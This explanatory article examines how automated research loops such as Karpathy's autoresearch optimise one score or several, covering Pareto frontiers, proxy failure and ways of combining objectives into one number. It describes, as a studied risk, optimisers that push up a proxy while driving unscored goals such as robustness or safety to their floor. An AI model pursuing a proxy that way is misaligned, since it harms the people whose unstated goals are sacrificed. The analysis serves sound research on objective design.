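# One Score or Several Objectives in Automated Research: Performance, Cost, Robustness and Safety

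## How automated research searches, and what it is told to optimise

In automated research, AI systems run a project's experiments with little human direction. A system proposes a *candidate* to test, such as a program, a molecule or a recipe for training a neural network. A procedure called the *evaluator* runs the candidate and returns one or more measurements, which the system uses to choose what to try next. Many systems rank all their candidates by a single number, called a *scalar objective*, but some, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, accept several metrics at once.

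People who set up an automated search usually have several goals. They may want a model that answers accurately, costs little to run, handles messy inputs and refuses to help with crimes. If the score measures only accuracy, nothing in the search prevents the other qualities from getting worse.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) sets out the usual loop as an algorithm for one AI agent working alone on neural-network designs:

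1. The agent reads the log of earlier experiments.
2. It proposes one change to the current best version, the "champion", and writes down its reasons.
3. It runs a single experiment and reads the main metric from the training log.
4. If the metric beats the champion's, the change stays and the new version becomes the champion. If not, the agent reverts the change.
5. The agent goes back to the log and starts again.

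*ConflictGuide* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) formalises the same loop. Let x be the current code, e an edit to it, and S the score, where lower is better. The gain from the edit is G = S(x) − S(x after e), and the plain loop keeps the edit when G is above zero. The agent chooses its next edit based on the current code and the list of past edits with their gains. Each experiment therefore gives the agent only one new number, so an edit that helped one behaviour a lot and hurt another a little looks the same as an edit that helped both slightly.

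The loop is also greedy, meaning that it keeps one current best version and accepts only edits that improve the score. It can therefore get stuck at a version that no single edit improves, even if a much better one is two or three edits away. In practice people add a stopping rule. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, stopped each run after 30 experiments, an hour, or about 15 experiments without improvement.

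### Karpathy's autoresearch

The best-known example is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small project that lets a coding agent improve the training of a small language model overnight. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released the repository in March 2026. Three files matter in its design. The first prepares the data and contains the evaluation code, and the agent may not change it. The second, train.py, holds the model, the optimiser and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The third, program.md, holds instructions that a human writes in plain English.

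Every run trains for exactly five minutes, which allows about 12 experiments an hour. The fixed time makes runs comparable whatever the agent changed. A bigger model that learns more from each step but takes longer over it, for example, scores better only if the extra learning outweighs the smaller number of steps. Because training time is a fixed budget in this search, the agent gets no credit for finishing early. The drawback, as Karpathy notes, is that results from different kinds of hardware are not comparable.

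The one metric is val_bpb, validation bits per byte. A language model reads text in chunks called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the actual next token probability p, its cost for that token is −log₂ p bits: zero if it was certain and right, one bit if it gave the token a 50% chance, and more as its surprise grows. Adding up these costs over a stretch of text that the model did not train on, and dividing by the length of the text in bytes, gives

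bits per byte = −(1 / number of bytes) × Σ log₂ p(token | earlier tokens).

Dividing by bytes rather than tokens makes the figure independent of the size of the vocabulary, the set of tokens a model can use. Karpathy says this is why it compares different architectures fairly. A larger vocabulary usually means longer tokens, and so fewer but harder predictions, which would change the loss per token even if the model were no better. A model scoring 0.991, roughly where the public version starts, could in principle compress 1,000 bytes of text to about 124. At 0.978, which the agent reached in under 100 trials, it could compress them to about 122. The search works by accumulating small gains like these.

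Under the instructions in program.md, the agent may use somewhat more GPU memory for a real gain, but not dramatically more. It should prefer simple code and turn down a tiny gain that needs a lot of awkward code. The val_bpb score measures neither memory use nor code complexity, so the agent has to apply this advice by its own judgement.

Some automated research setups include considerations other than performance in their rules. Askarbekuly and colleagues made simplicity an explicit tie-breaker between equally good solutions. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, capped memory at 80 gigabytes and gave any run that exceeded the limit a val_bpb of 100, about a hundred times worse than a valid result. This penalty discourages crashes but gives the search no reason to save memory below the limit, since using 79 gigabytes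 instead of 40 does not worsen a run's score.

Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reported that the autoresearch agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy maintains nanochat, a compact codebase for training language models. Its public leaderboard tracks "time to GPT-2", the hours that eight H100 GPUs need to train a model that beats OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score over 22 tests. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a private version of autoresearch found changes on a 12-layer model that carried over easily to a 24-layer one, and the record fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%. In a Hacker News thread, Karpathy added that a second round had brought it down to 1.65 hours, through new pieces of architecture as well as better settings.

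Several people in that thread thought the agent was mostly doing hyperparameter tuning, which means adjusting settings such as the learning rate, and that established algorithms would do it faster. Ferreira and colleagues tested a similar claim by giving nine search methods the same task and the same 24 hours of GPU time. TPE, a standard tuning algorithm, averaged 0.9768 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models of the time, reached 0.9770 by editing the code freely. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which Opus could override the proposals of a classical optimiser. These results give the critics some support, at least for this task and for the models of early 2026. They matter little for the question of what a search optimises, because all nine methods optimised the same score.

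The pattern spread quickly, helped by Karpathy's remark, which Kahn quotes, that it suits "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a variant on Liquid, the company's template software. Willison (2026) reports that this made Liquid's main operations 53% faster, and that the script Lütke used ran the existing test suite as well as the speed benchmark. Prime Intellect has since compared frontier models on how far they can reduce the number of training steps a small language model needs to reach a set loss, a measure that does not include how long each step takes.

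### The goal, the proxy and the number that comes back

People often conflate three things when they talk about "the metric". The *goal* is what people actually want. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity they use in its place. The *evaluator's output* is the number that one run of the test produced.

In Karpathy's case, the goal is something like a cheap way to train capable language models of many sizes. Time to GPT-2 is a proxy for that goal. The agent worked on another proxy, the val_bpb of a smaller model, which takes less time and compute to measure.

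Improving a proxy can fail to improve the goal even if every measurement is perfect. One commenter on Hacker News worried that, with five-minute runs, the agent might pick a change that speeds up early training but limits how good the model can ever get. The changes Karpathy adopted transferred to 24 layers, which is decent evidence that this did not happen with them, though it could still happen with the next batch. Some parts of the goal are never quantified. Before accepting a faster recipe into nanochat, the maintainers consider whether it bloats the code or seems too esoteric, and they require it to work for models of other depths.

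The evaluator's output can also differ from the proxy, and the simplest cause is chance. Karpathy once ran an identical nanochat training command seven times and got CORE scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677. The average beat GPT-2's score of 0.2565, but three of the seven runs fell short, so a single run could have led to the wrong conclusion. He finds validation loss (val_bpb) much less noisy, and for the 1.80-hour record he watched both. CORE averaged 0.2690, which left plenty of room to cut training further, but he didn't because the validation loss was only just better than the previous record's (0.71808 against 0.71854).

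Evaluators also contain mistakes. Askarbekuly and colleagues had agents write software to identify which verses of the Quran a person had recited, and scored it by adding up three kinds of error. The correct answers should have scored zero, but when the researchers tested them they scored about 0.008, because two of the recordings had inconsistent labels. Two of the agents' solutions scored lower, and therefore better, than the correct answers.

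In a loop that runs hundreds of experiments, gaps like these have many chances to affect the result. Goodhart's law is the related observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people optimise it.

### Performance, cost, robustness and safety as measurements

Performance, cost, robustness and safety are broad terms, and a search can use them only after someone has turned each into a measurement.

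*Performance* is how well a candidate does the intended task on ordinary inputs, for example the percentage of test questions it answers correctly.

*Cost* covers money, time, memory and energy, and a cost figure needs to specify whether it refers to training the model, using it or running the search. Training is a one-time cost. At the prices nanochat quotes, about $24 an hour for eight GPUs, a two-hour run costs about $48. Using the finished model adds a cost with every task, and the search has a separate cost.

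*Robustness* is how well performance holds up when conditions get worse. Researchers usually measure it by altering the test inputs and testing again. Xu and colleagues did this with a network that classifies the nodes of a graph. Its average loss was 0.784 on clean data and 0.808 on data they had deliberately contaminated. The result depends on the alteration, so a model that handles typing errors well may still fail on a foreign accent.

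*Safety* is the hardest of the four to define. A common measure is the safe-response rate, the percentage of risky requests in a fixed set for which the model's answer meets a written standard. The rate covers only the requests in that set. It also means little without a performance score next to it, because a model that refused everything would score 100%.

The following example is invented, and later sections reuse it. A search has produced four training recipes, and the evaluator has measured the model each one yields.

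| Recipe | Accuracy (%), higher is better | Cost ($ per 1,000 tasks), lower is better | Accuracy under altered inputs (%), higher is better | Safe-response rate (%), higher is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 84 | 6 | 68 | 80 |
| C | 80 | 4 | 70 | 95 |
| D | 79 | 7 | 66 | 78 |

A search that ranks by accuracy alone picks A, which is the worst of the four on everything else. Suppose the loop starts from D and then tests C, B and A in that order. Its log records three improvements, from 79 to 80 to 84 to 90. From C to A, the safe-response rate drops from 95 to 70 and the cost rises from $4 to $10.

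We can compare the recipes on all four measurements without deciding how much each measurement matters. One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If each objective fᵢ is written so that higher is better (cost gets a minus sign), x dominates y when fᵢ(x) ≥ fᵢ(y) for every i and fᵢ(x) > fᵢ(y) for at least one.

B dominates D because it is more accurate (84 against 79), cheaper ($6 against $7), more robust (68 against 66) and safer (80 against 78). C also dominates D, with an accuracy of 80, a cost of $4, a robustness of 70 and a safety score of 95. Someone who cares about these four objectives has no reason to choose D, however they weight them. A does not dominate D, because A costs more and does worse on robustness and safety.

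None of A, B and C dominates another. A is more accurate than B but worse on cost, robustness and safety, and the same is true of B compared with C. The set of candidates that no other candidate dominates is called the *Pareto frontier*, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and here it consists of A, B and C. The frontier shows the trade-offs between its members but does not rank them. Moving from C to B adds 4 points of accuracy, but it costs $2 more per 1,000 tasks and loses 2 points of robustness and 15 points of safety. Moving from B to A adds another 6 points of accuracy, but it costs a further $4 per 1,000 tasks and loses 8 points of robustness and 10 points of safety. Whether either trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the model is for.

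The frontier also depends on which objectives are measured. It shrinks to A if accuracy is the only objective, while C dominates every other option if accuracy is dropped and the other three objectives are kept. Membership of the frontier is uncertain because measurements are noisy. C beats D on accuracy by only one point, so if a second test put D at 81, C would no longer dominate it, though B still would.

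## How optimising one score harms the goals it leaves out

A search that ranks by accuracy alone would pick recipe A despite its other weaknesses, even if every measurement were exact. A goal left out of the score can be harmed because it competes with the scored goal for a limited resource, because the change that raises the score also damages it, or because nothing keeps it from getting worse as the search explores.

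Competition for resources is the simplest case. Suppose a model trains on exactly one million examples, some showing how to decline dangerous requests and others how to solve equations. If the score measures only equation solving, the search can raise it by replacing refusal examples with more equations. The refusal examples don't themselves make the model worse at mathematics, and with room for two million examples it could learn both skills.

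A single design change can improve one goal while harming another. A drug molecule has to bind tightly to its target protein, and chemists also want it to be "druggable", which here means that it resembles known drugs and is easy to make. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probe Before You Edit* that adding a greasy chemical group to fill a gap in the protein often improves the predicted binding, but also makes the molecule bigger and more complex, and so less druggable. They ran four existing systems in which language-model agents edit molecules step by step. When an agent aimed at one of the two goals and improved it, the other got worse in 61% to 88% of cases, depending on the system and the goal. Only 17% to 28% of all steps improved both. Some of this conflict arose because the agents didn't first test how each molecule responds to edits. The team's own system makes 12 trial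 edits to each molecule before it starts, and 53% of its steps improved both goals.

A goal left out of the score can also get worse even when it doesn't conflict with the score. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, rewarded a crystal generator for producing crystals with a density near 18 grams per cubic centimetre, a little below that of gold. Before measuring density, their system normally lets each crystal settle into a lower-energy shape and discards any that are unstable, duplicated or already known. When they left these steps out, the density approached its target about as quickly, but a much smaller share of the crystals were stable, unique and new, which the density curve alone would not have shown. The damage can also be slight. In *CrystalReasoner* (2026), two versions of a crystal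 generator scored slightly lower on structural validity, most likely because their reward no longer included the validity terms.

### A model of incomplete scores

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out how bad the competition for resources can get. Their model describes the world by L numbers, called attributes, and a person wants more of each. It has five parts:

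- The *utility* U(s) is how much the person values a state s. It rises whenever any attribute rises.
- The *constraint* C(s) ≤ 0 marks out the states that are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once C(s) reaches 0, raising one attribute means lowering another.
- Each attribute has a *floor*, a value it cannot go below.
- The *proxy* is a score that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.
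- A *robot*, their word for any AI system, keeps changing the state to push the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

If this process settles, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the room this frees to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

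Driving an ignored attribute to its floor may be tolerable, and their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is not. Suppose that for every level of utility u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Then, for any utility level, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring the person down to it, provided that the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, a robot could push at least one incomplete proxy to its maximum while utility keeps returning to u or better.

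When the condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), the utility it adds per unit of the constraint it uses up. The condition holds if each sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows, if U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and if every attribute always uses up at least some minimum amount of the constraint.

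In one example, a system recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the designers score only the first two. As the system optimises that score, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same thing happens with every other pair of attributes, so choosing a different pair would not have prevented the decline.

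### The model with two attributes

Let p be a model's performance and r its robustness, each in points above or below an acceptable level. Engineering time limits the total, so p + r ≤ 4. Let the utility be

U = −(2⁻ᵖ + 2⁻ʳ).

Each attribute adds a loss that halves with every point gained and doubles with every point given up. The score measures only p, and the search starts at p = 0 and r = 4.

| Performance p (the score) | Robustness r (ignored) | Utility U |
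|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −1.06 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.06 |
| 6 | −2 | −4.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −16.00 |
| 10 | −6 | −64.00 |

The score improves in every row. The first two points of performance are worth the robustness given up for them, because robustness was plentiful and performance was scarce. By p = 4 the benefit is gone, and each point of performance after that roughly doubles the loss.

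This result depends on several assumptions, and the most important is probably how low robustness can fall. If robustness could not fall below 0, the search would stop at the third row, with utility no lower than at the start. With a floor of −2, it would stop at a utility of −4.02. Real measurements such as accuracy have floors, so "utility falls without limit" is best read as "utility falls as far as the floor allows".

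For optimisation to do harm, the limit on the total also has to bind. With time for 20 points instead of 4, performance could rise to 16 before robustness had to fall. Utility must also have diminishing returns. If it were p + r, every trade would leave it at 4, and no amount of searching would do harm. Finally, the search has to continue past the second row, which is the best state available.

### The remedies

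The most direct remedy is to stop the ignored attributes from changing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if these attributes stay fixed and the proxy matches the person's utility for the other attributes, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. This is safe but can be restrictive. In the example above, it would block all progress because the whole budget is in use, so performance can rise only if robustness falls.

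Keeping a long and partly unknown list of attributes constant is also hard, so engineers often approximate it by keeping the whole system close to its starting point. Chen and colleagues penalised their crystal generator for moving away from the original model. Without the penalty, the generator could drift so far during training that it stopped producing sensible crystals, but a heavy penalty slowed progress towards the target.

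Another remedy is to keep revising the score. For this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an "efficient" robot, which lowers ignored attributes only to make room for scored ones. Without this assumption, the robot could wreck ignored attributes for almost no gain. It would then do harm however soon someone stepped in, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. With an efficient robot, the person scores whichever attributes currently have the highest sensitivity, lets the robot make a small improvement, and checks again. At the start of the two-attribute example, a small increase in performance is worth 16 times as much as the same increase in robustness, so the person should score p. At p = 2, a small increase in either is worth the same, and the person should stop.

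Combining both remedies gives the strongest guarantee. If the person always scores the most and least sensitive attributes, holds all the others fixed and keeps updating the choice, the process converges on the best possible state. But this requires the person to know how much each attribute currently matters to them, which they don't if they have forgotten about a goal.

### When one score is enough

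One score is enough for many searches, because designers can often ensure that the omitted goal cannot change. For example, every training run by Karpathy's agent lasts five minutes, so the agent cannot make runs longer.

Chemists can protect a goal that the score leaves out by building it into how a generator assembles molecules, but this may not protect other goals. Guo and Schwaller (2024), in *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models*, quote results for several generators that optimised only a docking score, which predicts how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. GraphGA edits molecules freely, and a route-planning program found no way to make any of its top 100 molecules. RGFN assembles molecules only from set building blocks and known types of reaction, and the program found routes for 65% of its top 100. But RGFN's rules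 did not ensure druglikeness. On a scale from 0 to 1, its molecules averaged only 0.23 and GraphGA's 0.32.

One score is also enough if the goals rise and fall together across the candidates that the search will actually consider. This is common early on, when most candidates have plain faults and fixing a fault helps everything. The danger is that the pattern can reverse at the top. Suppose the search that produced recipes A to D had also tried three rough drafts:

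| Recipe | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under altered inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | 60 | 45 |
| Draft 2 | 68 | 54 |
| Draft 3 | 74 | 61 |
| D | 79 | 66 |
| C | 80 | 70 |
| B | 84 | 68 |
| A | 90 | 60 |

The correlation between accuracy and robustness is 0.77 across all seven recipes, but −0.98 among recipes C, B and A. Someone who checked only the overall correlation might reasonably decide to score accuracy alone. That would work up to recipe C, but from there higher accuracy goes with lower robustness.

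Even if two goals improve together among ordinary candidates, they conflict on the Pareto frontier, where by definition a gain on one always comes with a loss on the other. The exception is when a single candidate is best at both, and only then is it safe to optimise one score without limit. Otherwise, the risk to the other goal depends on how close the search will get to the frontier, which a correlation measured on ordinary candidates cannot show.

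*Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning* (Park and Walsh, 2025) reports one case where two goals improved together and another where one improved as another got worse, although its system scored all the goals involved. Training a weak crystal generator raised the share of its crystals that were stable or nearly stable from 51.2% to 72.1%, and also increased novelty. In a separate comparison on a smaller dataset, a version with ten times the weight on diversity covered the range of known crystals better, but its stable or nearly stable share was 32.2%, compared with 40.9% at the lower weight.

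Where it is safe to use one score, doing so saves time, because each extra measurement has to be run on every candidate. A single score is also easier to debug, since an odd result comes from one measurement, whereas a drop in a combined score could come from any of its parts or from the way they were combined.

Adding goals also makes successes rarer. Guo and Schwaller gave their own generator 1,000 evaluations per run. When it optimised for docking and whether a synthesis route existed, it found between 24 and 49 distinct strong binders on average, depending on the configuration. When they added druglikeness and a quick estimate of how hard the molecule is to make, it found between 4 and 7. These molecules scored much higher on druglikeness, at 0.67 to 0.79 compared with 0.36 to 0.52. They were also lighter, because the druglikeness measure includes molecular weight, which was not a separate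 goal.

### Molecules and crystals that fail outside the score

Gao and Coley (2020), in *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models*, provide good evidence that harder searches do more damage to goals the score leaves out. They used ASKCOS, a program that plans chemical syntheses, to check the output of three molecule generators. ASKCOS found routes for 68.3% of a sample from ChEMBL, the database the generators started from. It found routes for 60.1% of the generators' top 100 molecules on design tasks classed as trivial, and for 30.2% on hard tasks. ASKCOS can fail to find a route for a molecule that can be made, as it did for many of the ChEMBL molecules, but that weakness applies to all three figures.

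Planning a synthesis can take minutes of processor time per molecule, so Gao and Coley instead multiplied the score by a term based on a quick estimate of how hard each molecule is to make. On the hard tasks, the share of molecules with a synthesis route rose from 30.2% to 80.2%. On some tasks the best molecule's original score fell by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they consider acceptable because a molecule that nobody can make has no use. They suggest that someone who needs only a handful of molecules can still optimise the original score alone, discard any molecule for which the synthesis planner ASKCOS finds no route, and add the extra term only if the remaining molecules are poor. On several tasks this would have left few molecules or none.

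The gap can be much wider for crystals. *LLEMA* (Abhyankar, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMatDesign, a language-model system that optimises one property at a time, on materials for acoustic devices. The task set limits on stiffness and on the response to electric fields. Of LLMatDesign's candidates, 47.59% met the limits, but only 0.13% counted as stable. The paper's own system, which scores several goals and follows rules from chemistry, reached 59.88% and 10.74%, so most of its candidates that met the limits were unstable too. The review *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) warns that agents may still produce high-scoring molecules that are unstable, toxic or difficult to make.

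### Constraints that people had not stated

Chemists have long known that a drug must be possible to make. In other searches, people discover which goals they left out only when they see the results. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied this among users of AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its scores. They worked with experts at Google DeepMind for nine months, then gave the system to 11 outside mathematicians, who ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months.

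One of the main problems the internal users had was "underspecified constraints". They usually started with a clear aim, such as fitting as many equal spheres as possible around a central one, but discovered many details of how to define the problem only once experiments were running. Finding the hidden constraints took them many months.

The outside mathematicians expected to revise their goals as they went. One participant's run history shows a series of short experiments, each a modified restart, before any that lasted several days. Another mathematician wanted a small number of flat cuts that together slice every edge of a shape, but the search made no progress because the score gave no credit for near misses. Partial credit would have helped the search, but the mathematician pointed out that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. A member of the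 AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could move around while complete solutions still scored best. Another user asked for "the best score that has no violations".

This evidence is qualitative, comes from the tool's own developers, and covers one system and one subject. It does not measure how often a missing constraint spoiled a run. Mathematical results are unusually easy to check, so people in other fields may well take longer to notice a constraint they forgot.

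In materials science, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) added each term and safeguard in their reward after an earlier version had gone wrong (*Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*). In one run, 53.5% of the crystals that passed as new, distinct and nearly stable were single elements packed in unfamiliar ways. Nobody wanted these crystals, but the benchmark had no rule to exclude them.

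*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes three attempts to deal with "metric fixation" in a search with one target. The agent received secondary metrics as well as the main one, its instructions explained why each metric mattered to users, and people checked the results between runs. All three helped, and the human checks caught the problem early, but the agent never questioned the metric it was given.

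## Combining several goals into one number

The obvious way to protect a goal that the score leaves out is to include it in the score. A search that ranks candidates by a single number then needs a rule, called a *scalarisation*, to combine several measurements into one. Three common scalarisations are the weighted sum, the weighted Chebyshev distance and the geometric mean, and they can select different candidates from the same measurements.

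### The weighted sum

The weighted sum multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results:

S(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x).

Here fᵢ(x) is candidate x's measurement on objective i, with higher values better. The weights are positive and usually add up to 1. The ratio of two weights is the exchange rate between their objectives, so with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, one point of the first objective is worth four points of the second. The candidate with the highest weighted sum is always on the Pareto frontier, because any candidate that dominated it would have a higher sum.

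The reverse does not hold, as recipes A to D from the first section show. Let w be the weight on accuracy and 1 − w the weight on the safe-response rate. We can exclude D because B and C both dominate it.

| Recipe | Accuracy (%) | Safe-response rate (%) | Weighted sum | w = 0.6 | w = 0.7 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 70 + 20w | 82.0 | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| B | 84 | 80 | 80 + 4w | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
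| C | 80 | 95 | 95 − 15w | 86.0 | 84.5 | 83.0 |

A beats B when w is above 0.625, and C beats B when w is below about 0.789. Together these ranges cover every weight, so no weighted sum selects B, even though B is on the frontier. C has the best score when w is below about 0.714, and A has the best score above that.

Geometry explains this. If accuracy is plotted on the horizontal axis and the safe-response rate on the vertical axis, points with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising the sum means sliding that line outwards until it touches the last candidate. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes the same geometry for any number of objectives, with a flat surface in place of the line. The line from C to A passes through an accuracy of 84 and a safe-response rate of 85. B has the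 same accuracy but a rate of only 80, so it lies below that line, and a sliding line always touches A or C last. If B's rate were 86, it would win, but only for values of w between about 0.69 and 0.73.

People who can use two models at once can also reach the point on the line above B. Sending 40% of tasks at random to A and 60% to C would give an average accuracy of 84% and an average safe-response rate of 85%, which is better than B. Missing B is therefore no loss if only those averages matter, but it is a loss if there can be only one model, or if a person with a dangerous request could keep resending it until it reached A.

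Whether B sits in a dent also depends on which objectives are compared. For accuracy and robustness, B is above the line from C to A, with a robustness of 68 compared with the line's 66 at the same accuracy. A weighted sum of those two measurements selects B whenever the weight on accuracy is between about 0.33 and 0.57.

De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, set out the general condition. If the set of achievable results, together with everything worse than them, is convex, meaning that it has no dents, then every candidate on the frontier gets the best weighted sum for some choice of weights. The three researchers also tested real design problems in topology optimisation, in which software decides where to put material in a structure such as a bridge. They found that a frontier can consist of pieces from different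 families of designs, with dents and jumps where one family takes over from another, whereas the literature often shows smooth frontiers without dents. On some of the frontiers with dents and jumps, the weighted sum found clusters of designs with gaps between them. An automated search that mixes very different kinds of program or training recipe could plausibly produce the same pattern. If a frontier bends inwards along its whole length, as with A, B and C, a weighted sum returns only the two extremes (*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, 2024).

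### Units and normalisation as hidden weights

The effect of a weight depends on the units. If a search subtracts cost from accuracy with equal weights, and cost is in dollars per 1,000 tasks, the scores are 80 for A, 78 for B and 76 for C, so A ranks first. With cost in dollars per 10,000 tasks, the scores are −10, 24 and 40, so C ranks first, although the recipes are the same. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, gives scales and units as one reason people struggle to interpret weights. He built an assistant that turns plain-language requests into optimisation settings for the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway.

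The usual remedy is to rescale each measurement so that the worst value becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. Among A, B and C, accuracy covers 10 points and the safe-response rate 25, so after rescaling, one point of accuracy counts as much as 2.5 points of safety. With equal weights, A and C then tie at 0.5. But the rescaling depends on which candidates are in the pool. Suppose the pool also includes a rough draft with an accuracy of 60% and a safe-response rate between 70% and 95%. Accuracy now covers 30 points, so each point counts for less, and C beats A by 0.83 to 0.5. Fixing the ranges before the search starts avoids this problem.

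Normalisation also matters when designers use the score to train a model directly. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method for language models, samples several responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. *Decomposer* (2026) and *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warn that if designers add several rewards together before this step, the reward with the largest spread can dominate, whatever its stated weight.

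Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that adding rewards before normalising them also loses information. Suppose two responses each face two pass-or-fail tests, and the first response fails both. GRPO gives the responses scores of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second passes one test or both, so passing both earns no more credit than passing one. Their method normalises each reward separately before adding, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the second response passes both. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Average accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 30.2% under GRPO, and 80.7% of responses had the right format, compared with 76.3%. Normalising separately still amounts to choosing weights, because it can give a trivial difference in one reward as much influence as a large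 difference in another.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) shows how to choose a scale deliberately. It trains agents that search for documents and then answer a question, and it scores both the answer and the progress of the search from 0 to 1. The search score is multiplied by 0.25 and added to the answer score, so it can separate two agents with similar answers but can never lift a completely wrong answer above a perfect one. The team chose 0.25 after applying several coefficients to thousands of saved attempts and counting how often each one reversed the ranking of two answers. This check takes little work, and most automated research runs that keep a log could copy it.

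### When changing the weights does not change the priorities

In training, a weight may have little effect if one goal is much easier than another. Liu and colleagues rewarded a mathematics model for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. On the AIME competition problems, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Changing the reward rule worked better. When the model earned the length reward only for correct answers, and each reward was normalised separately, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

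*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compared nine methods of combining goals, including the weighted sum and a smoothed version of the Chebyshev distance, by training models to be accurate, concise and clear. On one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, one method failed to learn, and the other eight improved conciseness and clarity while accuracy fell. On another, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, accuracy fell in this way only with the weighted sum, so the outcome depended on the model as well as the method.

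Their explanation is that a small training step changes goal m roughly in proportion to the covariance between its reward and the combined score, across the responses the model currently gives. For a weighted sum, this is

Cov(r_m, S) = Σ wⱼ Cov(r_m, rⱼ).

Suppose correctness has a variance of 0.10 and a covariance of −0.06 with brevity, because this model's short answers are often wrong. With equal weights, the covariance between correctness and the score is 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02, so accuracy improves. With weights of 0.3 on correctness and 0.7 on brevity, the covariance is 0.030 − 0.042 = −0.012, so training lowers accuracy even though accuracy is part of the score. Because the covariance changes as the model learns, weights that work at the start can fail later.

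### Distance from an ideal point

The *weighted Chebyshev distance*, after the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, starts from an *ideal point* made up of the best value found on each objective. For accuracy and safety this is (90, 95), which no single recipe achieves. The score is the candidate's largest weighted shortfall from that point:

T(x) = max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ* − fᵢ(x)),

where zᵢ* is the ideal value for objective i. The lowest distance wins. With 0.65 on accuracy and 0.35 on the safe-response rate, B wins:

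| Recipe | Weighted accuracy shortfall | Weighted safety shortfall | Distance (the larger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 × 0 = 0 | 0.35 × 25 = 8.75 | 8.75 |
| B | 0.65 × 6 = 3.90 | 0.35 × 15 = 5.25 | 5.25 |
| C | 0.65 × 10 = 6.50 | 0.35 × 0 = 0 | 6.50 |
| D | 0.65 × 11 = 7.15 | 0.35 × 17 = 5.95 | 7.15 |

B wins for any accuracy weight between 0.6 and about 0.81. Candidates at equal distance lie on an L-shaped line instead of a straight one, and the corner of the L can reach into the dent. The weights also have a different meaning than in a weighted sum, which selects C with the same 0.65 and 0.35.

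*Multi-objective variational curves* (2023) states the general result for two objectives. A candidate wins for some positive weights if and only if no other candidate beats it on both objectives. This covers the whole frontier, including its dents, but it also includes some candidates that are not on the frontier. For example, B dominates a hypothetical recipe E with an accuracy of 82 and a safe-response rate of 80, but both have a distance of 5.25 because the rule counts only the larger weighted shortfall, which is the same for both. The standard fix, which Ceyhan includes in his formula, is to add a small multiple of the sum of the weighted shortfalls. With a multiple of 0.01, B's distance becomes 5.34 and E's becomes 5.35, so B wins.

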